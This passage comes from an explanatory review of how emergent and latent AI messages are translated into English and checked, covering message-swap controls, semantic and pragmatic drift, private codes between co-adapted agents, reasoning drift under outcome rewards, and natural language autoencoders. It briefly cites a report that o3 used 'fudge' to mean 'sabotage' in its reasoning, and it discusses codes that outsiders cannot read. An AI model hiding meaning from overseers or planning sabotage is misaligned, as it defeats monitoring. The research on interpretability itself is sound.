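$$\frac{T - E}{O - E} = \frac{0.85 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.25.$$

The listener's own observations can raise the starting score further. If the listener has a camera that covers one of the two junction positions, the empty translation scores 90%. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes an extreme case in which agents with large enough networks memorised their environment and solved the task without using the language.

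Suppose there is no camera and the speaker sends messages only from the two junction positions. The translator renders every message as "banana". A listener that has learned to wait whenever any text appears is right every time. This is the simplest form of the incidental cue from the shapes game. If an experimenter blocks the messages, the score falls from 100% to 80%. Swapping in the translation of a different message changes nothing, because every translation is the same. Swapping tests whether the listener needs the right message, while blocking tests only whether it needs one at all.

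### Agents that communicate about noise

A listener can also use a message fully while the message carries much less information than it seems to. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained pairs of agents on a game that Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2017. Both agents see the same two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The speaker knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener picks a photograph. In a harder version, the listener sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which ought to push the agents towards naming the objects.

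Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on random noise, which contains no objects to name. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

When the experimenters swapped which piece of noise was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents were comparing the two inputs on some low-level property. A symbol might mean something like "the one with more of this feature", which is enough when the listener can see both candidates. They found the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, and two symbols are too few to name the 463 kinds of object in the photographs.

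A translator might render a symbol as "beaver" because it often accompanies beavers. The agents do nearly as well when there is no beaver to talk about, so their success is not good evidence for that translation. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares codes like theirs to hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from raw data. In its game, the listener has to find the target among 128 images, so that the message has to carry more information.

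### Messages that the listener ignores

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two things that communication requires. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that some message changes how the other agent behaves. Lowe and colleagues found agents that showed positive signalling even when the other agent showed no positive listening.

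Their agents played games in which each chose one of two, four or eight actions, and a table gave the reward for every combination. Both agents saw the whole table, which changed at random every round, and exchanged messages before acting. After training, an agent's message carried information about its own next action. In the two-action games, the mutual information between message and action (a measure that is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other) was 0.202.

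Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose messages were always replaced with random ones before delivery, and the mutual information was still 0.198. They also changed the message in 1,000 test games between normally trained agents and recorded how the listener's action probabilities shifted. In 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games, the message's influence was within 2% of the lowest possible value.

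The cause was that one set of layers fed both the action and the message, so whatever separated the inputs by action also affected the message. With separate networks for the two, the mutual information fell to 0.028. The listeners also had little to gain from using the messages, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the reward table alone.

So "I'm going to take the first action" could be a fairly accurate translation of one of these messages, with a belief score above chance, even if the listener would do just as well with a blank message. The belief score measures what a reader could learn from a message, not whether the agent that received it learned anything.

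Conversely, a signal can change what agents do even if it depends on nothing they have seen. Two drivers could avoid crashes by agreeing to treat a random flash as a traffic light, with one going first on red and the other on green. Lowe and colleagues checked for this possibility and ruled it out for their agents.

They also warn against simply removing the channel after training. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so one that has always received messages may fail when they are replaced with zeros, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

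### Swapping messages between language models

This warning matters for current systems in which language models pass internal vectors to each other. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests LatentMAS, where one model hands another its cache, the intermediate results it has stored for the text processed so far. On a set of medical exam questions, the receiving model answered 75.2% correctly. Setting the cache to zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. That drop is not strong evidence that the receiver was using what the sender had worked out about the question, because a cache from a different question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache reduced accuracy to zero, even though the receiver could answer most of the questions without help.

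The same system gave the opposite result when the sender knew something the receiver couldn't work out. The sender saw four pairs of nonsense words, and the receiver had to say which of four words went with a given partner. With the matching cache, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from another question, it got about 11% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often gave the answer that fitted that cache.

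A second system, C2C, translates one model's cache into another's format. On the same task, its receiver scored 23% with either the right cache or a wrong one, but only 6% with zeros in place of the cache. An experimenter who compared the right cache only with zeros would have concluded that the sender's information was reaching the receiver.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate the effect of receiving any LatentMAS message from the effect of receiving the right one. On competition mathematics, messages raised the accuracy of the smaller of two models by 15.00 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so the content of the right message added 6.67. With only 60 problems, the 95% interval for that added gain runs from 0.4 to 12.5. On school arithmetic, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and receiving the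 right one raised it by 5.17, for a net loss of 1.00. Cheng and colleagues, using more problems and different settings, found that the right message added only 1.52 points for the same model and benchmark, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

### Interlat: removal, replacement and statistical moments

The developers of a system can run these controls themselves. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat, where one language model writes a plan for a simulated household task and sends the vectors from its last layer instead of the text. A second model, the actor, then has 20 steps to complete the task. Du and colleagues tried three substitutes for the right message:

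- no message at all;
- the message from another task;
- random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the original message, which are its first two statistical moments.

The table gives the actor's success rate with the right message and how many percentage points it drops under each control. "Seen" and "unseen" are the benchmark's two sets of test tasks.

| Actor | Tasks | Right message | Loss: no message | Loss: another task's message | Loss: moments only |
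|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seen | 70.5% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unseen | 65.4% | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Seen | 61.2% | 10.7 | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Unseen | 57.5% | 13.4 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Seen | 70.7% | 7.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Unseen | 70.9% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Every control lowers success, so the actors depend on the messages to some extent, but they would achieve most of their success without any message. The larger Qwen model completes 62% of seen tasks with no message, against 70% with the right one. On unseen tasks, the right message raises LLaMA's success by 12.5 points, and a message about something else still raises it by 5.

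Du and colleagues take the moments-only results as evidence that the actor uses finer structure in the messages. The larger Qwen model's results support this only weakly, since it did almost as well on unseen tasks with the random vectors. It may still have used the content, because the random vectors took their mean from the message for the same task, and that mean might be enough to indicate what the task is about. When Du and colleagues also set the mean to zero, the loss on unseen tasks rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

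Interlat's training also rewards the actor for responding differently to right and wrong messages. Cheng and colleagues point out that the actor's sensitivity is therefore partly a result of how it was trained. Without that part of the training, success on seen tasks fell to 58.8%, and Du and colleagues report that the actor learned to ignore the messages.

### Diffusion models: when the wrong message is worse than none

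Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, ran similar controls on diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers. The tasks split information between two agents:

- In the chain task, each agent holds some of the facts needed to follow a series of lookups.
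- In the code task, one agent knows which code is wanted and the other has the table of codes.
- In the science task, each agent gets one of the two facts that support the answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Task | No message | Right message | Wrong message | Loss: no message | Loss: wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| Code | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 90.2 | 100.0 |
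| Science | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 8.2 | 34.0 |

The losses are large where the receiver can't do the task alone. On the science questions, it can usually find the answer by itself, and the right message adds only 8.2 points. The 34-point loss from a wrong message is a poor measure of how much the right one helps, because about 26 of those points come from the receiver being misled.

In a more specific test, Gazzaev and colleagues changed a single fact on the sender's side of the chain task. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. In the code task it did so every time. This identifies a particular fact that the message conveys, which is more than showing that the right message matters.

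### Why dependence doesn't make a translation true

Gazzaev and colleagues say that their results don't show a human-readable language. Suppose a translator renders a message in the science task as the supporting fact the sender had read. The message might instead mean "I think the answer is C", which is plausible because the training encouraged messages to preserve the answer's label. Under either reading, substituting a message from another question should lower accuracy, especially since the experimenters chose replacements from questions with a different answer wherever they could. A better test would swap messages between questions that have the same answer letter but different supporting facts. If accuracy didn't fall, that would be evidence against translating the message as a scientific fact.

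Experimenters can also give the listener a translation from another round. If success falls, the listener depends on the translation, but the translation may still be false. A listener trained together with its translator could be recovering information from wording that is false as ordinary English.

The game with three shapes shows how badly this control can mislead. The translator that falsely calls the hexagon "few" has an outcome score of 5/6. If the listener instead receives a translation from a randomly chosen round, the score falls to 11/18, a loss of about 0.22. The truthful translator, which calls the hexagon "many", has a score that falls from 2/3 to 5/9, a loss of about 0.11. The listener therefore depends twice as much on the false translator's output as on the truthful translator's.

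## What does training a translator on outcomes do to meaning?

Developers can train a translator by trial and error. The translator produces texts, a listener acts on them, and training makes the texts that earned the most reward more likely. Simple calculations suggest three ways this can change what the texts mean, and experiments since 2019 show signs of all three.

### Equal rewards for true and false texts

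Suppose the translator keeps a score for each text it might produce, and produces texts with higher scores more often. If it produces text $t$ with probability $p_t$, and that text earns a reward of $r_t$, then a step of training changes the score of $t$, on average, in proportion to

$$p_t\,(r_t - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the texts it might produce. (This holds when the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, which is the usual arrangement in neural networks.)

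In the game with eight shapes and levers for size, suppose the speaker's message names a large hexagon and the listener relies on the size word. The average reward at the start is 0.9.

| Text | Probability at the start | Reward | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a large one" | 0.4 | 1 | +0.04 |
| "a large triangle" | 0.3 | 1 | +0.03 |
| "a large hexagon" | 0.2 | 1 | +0.02 |
| "a small hexagon" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 |

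Training gets rid of "a small hexagon". The average reward then approaches 1, the changes shrink to nothing, and the other three texts stay in use. The false "a large triangle" ends up more common than the true "a large hexagon" because it started out more common. Training does not favor one text over another when both put the listener in the same decision region, so which of them survive depends on the starting point.

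With a small penalty for length, training would favour shorter translations. If each word lowers the reward by 0.01, "a large hexagon" scores 0.97 and "large" scores 0.99, so the translations would eventually stop mentioning the number of sides.

### Why overstatement can pay

Suppose the speaker's message leaves a probability of 0.6 that the listener should stop and 0.4 that it should go, and that the listener acts with probabilities equal to its beliefs. After an honest translation, it stops 60% of the time and is right with probability

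$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

If the translator says "certainly stop", the listener always stops and is right with probability 0.60. More generally, if the true probability of "stop" is $p$ and the translation makes the listener believe $q$, the expected reward is $(1-p) + (2p-1)q$. When $p$ is above 0.5, the expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, so even a message that favours stopping by 0.51 to 0.49 earns the most when translated as "certainly stop".

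Exaggeration wouldn't help a listener that always chose the likelier action, because that listener would be right 60% of the time after either translation. But neural networks usually adjust their choices gradually as their beliefs change, at least during training. Exaggeration would also raise the simplest belief score, which isn't proper, from 0.52 to 0.60, while worsening the average squared error of the belief from 0.24 to 0.40.

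The incentive also depends on how the developer calculates the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the right answer, the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals $p$, so honesty maximizes it.

### When the listener learns too

In the game with three shapes, the translator that called the hexagon "few" had an outcome score of 5/6 because its listener had to guess on hearing "many". If the listener also learns, the score rises to 1, because this translator says "many" only for the small shape and the listener learns to pull the "small" lever whenever it hears the word. The truthful translator says "many" for one large shape and one small one, so learning doesn't help its listener and its score stays at 2/3.

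For the trained listener, "few" now means "large". On hearing "few", it correctly gives each of the two large shapes a probability of 1/2. Its belief score is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an outsider who reads the same words as English. The outsider is certain of the wrong shape whenever the speaker has the hexagon. The two models have co-adapted, meaning that they adjusted to each other in training, so their messages work for them but not for outsiders. They now use a private code, which is wording that is false as ordinary language but still gives the partner information.

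Co-adaptation can even reverse the meaning of a phrase. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a game in which an instructor sees a triangle, which calls for red, or a square, which calls for blue. The instructor sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let $a$ be the probability that the instructor sends the correct command, and $b$ the probability that the executor does what the words say. Training moves $a$ in proportion to $b - \tfrac12$, and $b$ in proportion to $a - \tfrac12$. The sum $a + b - 1$ therefore keeps its sign and moves further from zero, so if it starts negative, the two commands end up with their meanings swapped.

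Suppose the developers have taught the executor English fairly well, so that $b = 0.7$, but the instructor starts with $a = 0.2$. The sum is below zero, so both probabilities fall to 0. The pair then succeeds every time, but uses "push red" to mean blue. If $a$ had started at 0.35, the pair would also have ended up succeeding every time, but with ordinary English. If the executor had stopped learning at 0.7, the instructor would have learned the correct commands from any starting point, but the pair would have succeeded only 70% of the time.

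Jacob and colleagues call such changes semantic drift, which happens when agents move away from the ordinary meanings of human words as they train on task reward. They also prove that training on two tasks at once can prevent the drift in this game.

### English that degrades as the German improves

The clearest demonstration comes from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both first learned from human translations of recorded talks. The researchers then trained them together on 30,000 photographs with captions in all three languages. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, while the second learned to predict that caption from the first model's English. The researchers withheld the human English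 captions from both models and used them to measure how far the English had drifted.

Because nothing penalized length, the English messages became extremely long, often repeating one word, so the researchers limited each message to the length of the French sentence. They measured both translations with BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
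|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for likely English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for likely English and for fitting the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. Training only the second model achieved about 6 of those 8 points without any drift, bringing the German score to 22.37.

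In one run, the first model started to write "punk" for "child". Its English sentence about a child sitting on a rock began "a punk sitting sitting", but the second model still produced a correct German sentence about a child. The human captions used "child" in 35 of the test examples, and the model wrote "punk" in 15 of them. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the models must have formed the link while training together.

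Other examples are weaker evidence of a private code. In one, the English description of an old man in a black jacket contained no word for "man", but the German did. The second model may have guessed "man" because so many captions are about men. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) gives similarly garbled examples from its own agents, such as "two children dig holes in the planplanplan". It also shows that some errors predate the task training, such as one model's rendering of skiers in front of a lodge as "the health are in front of the bed".

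Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a reward for English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. This can make a message read like English without making it an accurate translation, because "democracy is a political system" is good English even if the French was about elephants. The second, visual grounding, rewarded messages that let a separate model identify the photograph the caption described.

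The reward for likely English raised the English BLEU score by 9 points, but most of the gain seems to have come from grammar. On a separate set of talks, the reward raised the share of the human translation's nouns that the first model used from 38% to 39%, and the share of its verbs from 17% to 18%. Adding visual grounding raised these to 43% and 26%. Some words also took on new meanings with the language reward alone, as "punk" had, though to a lesser extent. The researchers found no such cases with both rewards. Grounding alone did little for the English score, which reached only 14.20. The best English score after joint training, 26.24, came from combining grounding with a language model trained on photo captions. That is slightly below the 27.18 from before joint training, but the combination also reached 27.86 in German.

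The models that kept closer to English also produced better German, so success in this experiment did not require drift. The pair trained on task reward alone had learned a worse code than it could have.

### True captions with a hidden meaning

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separate three kinds of drift:

- In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical.
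- In semantic drift, it stops matching what it describes, as when one of their speakers used "tree" for the ground.
- In pragmatic drift, the text is fluent and true, but the partner takes it to mean something that a person would not.

Their agents played a reference game with pairs of clip-art scenes. Most speakers had first learned to write captions, and then trained with a listener that was learning too. The researchers also tested each speaker with people, and with a fixed listener that had learned from well-chosen human captions. These are the success rates on pairs of similar scenes:

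| Speaker | Training partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, never taught English | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Captions only, no task reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then task reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original captions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Task reward used only to choose among captions from a frozen model | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

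Training the caption writer on task reward made it communicate better with its partner but much worse with people. One of its messages was "it is camping" followed by a long string of "camping". The speaker in the last row could only choose among 20 captions and couldn't change how they were written. People understood it better than any other speaker in the table.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was good English and true. When training could change only the choice of caption, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the partner's rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. If each human figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main experiment, that fall is just under two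 standard errors and could be partly chance. The evidence is stronger that the partner's success rate rose relative to people's.

In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the speaker's partner picked the right one. The two agents might have come to use the sentence to signal a yellow hat or a darker picture. A translator that behaved like this would pass any check on whether its sentences were true, but its readers would still miss what the listener had learned.

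### Translating for a classifier

In *Machine Translation for Machines*, Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) deliberately translated for a classifier instead of human readers. They translated German and Italian tweets into English so that an English classifier could label them positive or negative. The classifier had been trained on 1.6 million English tweets and stayed fixed. The translator's reward was the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For each tweet, the translator randomly sampled five candidate translations, and training made the one with the highest reward more likely.

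The classifier's F1 score rose from 83.2 to 84.4 for German and from 81.6 to 84.5 for Italian, close to the 85.1 it scored on the English versions of the same tweets. But the new translations' BLEU scores were close to zero. Positive tweets were translated as "It's good!", "I'm happy" or "I'm grateful", and negative ones as "it is not good!" or "I'm sorry".

All the effects calculated for a fixed listener appear here. The classifier distinguishes only two states, so a translation can drop everything else in the tweet without lowering the reward. The reward is a plain probability instead of its logarithm, so making a mildly positive tweet sound as positive as possible increases it. The translator had in effect become a classifier that output its label as an English sentence.

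The same reward did no such damage when the translator produced one candidate per tweet during training instead of picking the best of five. The F1 score rose less, but BLEU improved by 0.83 points for German and 1.37 for Italian. Tebbifakhr and colleagues found that this translator's average reward hardly rose during training. They suspect that it gained mainly from practice on tweets, so its translations may have stayed faithful because it barely learned from the reward.

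### Does drift persist in current models?

All these experiments used small, very old networks. The closest recent evidence concerns a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The same network writes and reads the reasoning, so speaker and listener always adapt together.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that if the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language while the reward never falls below its starting level. This is the general form of the indifference effect, and it shows only that drift is possible. The paper also proves that training on a fixed set of written examples limits how far the reasoning can drift.

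The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, five times with a reward for correct answers and five times on written solutions. They then showed parts of each model's reasoning, without the question, to three other language models and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after training on written solutions, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

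Sullivan and Koller think drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. Their explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess because it rests on only one model of that kind. They also found that reward-trained copies of Llama or Gemma followed one another's reasoning less well than copies trained on written solutions did, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

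The test measures how easily a reader can predict an answer, so it can't distinguish changed word meanings from missing steps. In one example, a word's meaning does seem to have changed, because a model's reasoning called the cost of grooming a dog the cost of the dog. The reasoning also affected the answers. When the researchers swapped in different reasoning, the models gave their original answers a much lower probability.

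Sullivan and Koller claim that nobody can limit drift without limiting reward. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it measures drift in the reasoning and the answer together. A model that reasoned in ordinary English and always answered correctly would count as infinitely far from human language, because people sometimes answer wrongly. They acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people can't solve, a correct answer after human-like reasoning would mean that the reasoning had changed its meaning. But a model could also reason correctly in plain English about a problem that most people get wrong. The translation experiment by Lee and colleagues, where less drift went with better German, also suggests that limiting drift needn't limit reward in practice.

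Larger models show signs of related behavior. Sullivan and Koller cite work from 2025 in which leading reasoning models produced unreadable passages and performed considerably worse without them. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". This resembles the use of "punk" for "child", but the shift in meaning is smaller because "fudge" already suggests dishonesty.

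The evidence on two models trained together is older. *Xeno-Interpretability*, a review published in September 2026, still relies on the 2019 translation experiment for the claim that such pairs drift away from human language. Outcome rewards still cause drift in some recent models' reasoning, but it is uncertain how far two current language models would drift if they trained as speaker and listener.

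### Where meaning survives

When the listener is fixed, it and the speaker can't adapt to each other, and several studies suggest that outcome training can then leave meaning largely intact. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained speakers with the fixed listener instead of a learning one, people's success rate rose from 69% to 75% for the caption writer with a penalty, and from 81% to 86% for one of the speakers that chose among ready-made captions. It fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, for a speaker that practised captioning and the game together. That speaker succeeded 80% of the time with the fixed listener, so it had still learned habits that worked better on the listener than on people.

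In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues used a stronger listener, CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They trained a captioning model to describe a photograph so that CLIP could pick it out of 100. CLIP stayed fixed, and the reward was the log probability it assigned to the right photograph. On web images from the Conceptual Captions dataset, CLIP's success rate rose from 82.5% with the model's original captions to 94.4% with its captions after training, compared with 81.6% for captions written by people.

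On that dataset, training made the captions less like the human ones, and BLEU fell from 7.32 to 3.92. But many of the human captions there describe their images poorly. For one image, the original model exactly reproduced the human caption, "digital art selected for the #", while the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". On a different set of photographs, with more descriptive captions, the same training raised BLEU from 8.50 to 13.99. Dessì and colleagues also report that people could pick out the right web image more easily from the trained model's captions than from the original model's or the human ones. A low similarity score therefore doesn't always mean that a text has lost its meaning.

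In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model by rewarding it for how well a fixed language model answered multiple-choice questions about an image from the caption alone. They removed questions that a model could answer without the image, shuffled the options, and averaged the score over several questions per caption. The trained model, with 3 billion parameters, wrote captions about as informative as those of a 72-billion-parameter model and beat the baseline by an average of 8.4%. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

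The sentiment classifier was a fixed listener too, and its translator lost nearly everything. The tasks differed in how much information they required. Labelling a tweet takes at most one bit, while picking one photograph out of 100 takes up to 6.6 bits, and a varied set of questions may take more. The more distinctions a translator has to support, the fewer ways it has to succeed without describing what is there. Human partners may have a similar effect. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), invented languages that developed between people and language models were more like those that developed between people than those that developed between models.

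The fixed listener isn't the only cause of the results in these studies. Xing and colleagues also penalised their model for moving away from its original behaviour, and *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes a similar penalty for a model that writes student summaries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems that describe a model's internal vectors in English. It attributes the descriptions' readability to such a penalty and to the models' initial training, because the reward doesn't require readable text. Even a long list of questions leaves some details untested. If no question covers the colour of a car in the background, a caption that gets it wrong earns the same reward as one that gets it right.

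## Do text descriptions of a language model's activations show the same failure?

Most of the translators discussed so far worked on messages between two agents. Researchers also try to describe in words the vectors inside a single language model, which are not sent to another agent. In an early attempt, researchers found that such vectors can work well for a task even when the words nearest to them describe something else.

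In prompt tuning, developers adapt a language model to a task without changing the model. They place a short list of vectors in front of each input, where the words of an instruction would go, and adjust the vectors until the model does the task well. A simple way to read the vectors is to replace each one with the word whose own vector is nearest. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the resulting text can be almost anything.

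The researchers picked 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences. They then trained prompts both to do the task well and to stay close to the vectors of the chosen text. The language model GPT-2 labelled 92.4% of film reviews correctly with ordinary learned prompts and 91.9% with these, although their nearest words reproduced the unrelated text almost exactly. In four of the five tasks, accuracy fell by no more than 2% and the overlap with the chosen text was at least 94%. With one prompt, the model classified the sentiment of reviews even though the prompt's nearest words were a line of computer code. Prompts that stayed close to a correct description of the task did no better.

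This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word, and a deep network can respond differently to each of them. Khashabi and colleagues searched for such prompts, so their result doesn't show how misleading an ordinary prompt's nearest words would be. The network also achieved its high accuracy using the vectors, not the words. A translator faces a harder test if a listener has to work from the words alone.

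### How a natural language autoencoder works

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one position in its input. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and applied it to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

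An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study, known as the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads those paragraphs, without seeing the activation or the original text, and outputs a vector. Training goes as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the target model and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Scale each activation to length 1.
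2. Cut texts off at random points, and ask another language model which features of each text a model would use to predict the next words. Its answers are mostly summaries of the text.
3. Train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summaries. This stage is called the warm start.
4. Let the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its starting behaviour.

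Developers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained. With $h$ for an activation, $\hat h$ for the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ for the average of all activations, it is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

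### Why reconstruction is an outcome score

The verbaliser is the translator, and the reconstructor is the listener, whose action is to output a vector. The reconstruction error is therefore an outcome score. It measures how far that vector is from the original activation, not whether the text is true.

This score is much more demanding than the score for pulling a lever or labelling a tweet. An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and if a description leaves out too much, some of the numbers recovered from it will be wrong. The score also depends on the text itself, whereas the nearest words to a learned prompt were never used to perform the task. But a description can still score well while failing in the ways seen in the earlier games.

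One reason is that different beliefs can lead to the same best action. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the lowest error a reconstructor can expect depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A true description, "east or west", rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor can't use the description to improve its guess, and the expected squared error is 2 with or without it.

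Another reason is that the reconstructor learns together with the verbaliser, so the two can adapt to each other. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the warm start in early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the more general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a host who points out a guest as "the man with the blue umbrella" has identified him even if the umbrella is green, as long as nobody else has a similar one.

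Nobody can compute a belief score directly, because there is no independent record of what an activation contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates claims about the input text, claims about what the activation holds, and claims about the model's processing, such as its plans. An investigator can check only the first kind by reading the input, so most of the tests below check that kind, although people want NLAs mainly for claims about what the model is thinking.

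### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims and compare each one with the input text. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the checking model found support for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually on topic. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a mention of a particular Korean chronicle that was not in the text. When a user asked for a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the NLA invented the line "Wearing my white jacket".

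The same researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that were on topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy for reconstruction error to be a reliable test of individual claims, but they suggest why false claims survive training. A made-up reference to a Korean chronicle still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean history. Similarly, in the game of shapes, "few" was false of the hexagon but still indicated to the listener that the shape was large.

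For the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even though true claims help more. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the descriptions became less reliable. Their combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Both rose as training went on, so these correlations don't show that accurate reconstruction requires false claims.

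Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model read only the descriptions and answered multiple-choice questions about features of the input text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the descriptions with the input text.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
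|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A reader can learn a good deal from a description even when at least three-quarters of its claims have no support in the source text. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the text as being about someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could use this description to choose the right continuation out of ten, but would get the person's name wrong.

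The last column probably overstates how often the NLAs misdescribe the activation. If a model plans to end a poem with "rabbit" but hasn't written the word yet, a description that mentions the plan is accurate even though the text doesn't support it. This can't explain the invented surnames or the invented quotations from the input, though.

### Starting from false descriptions

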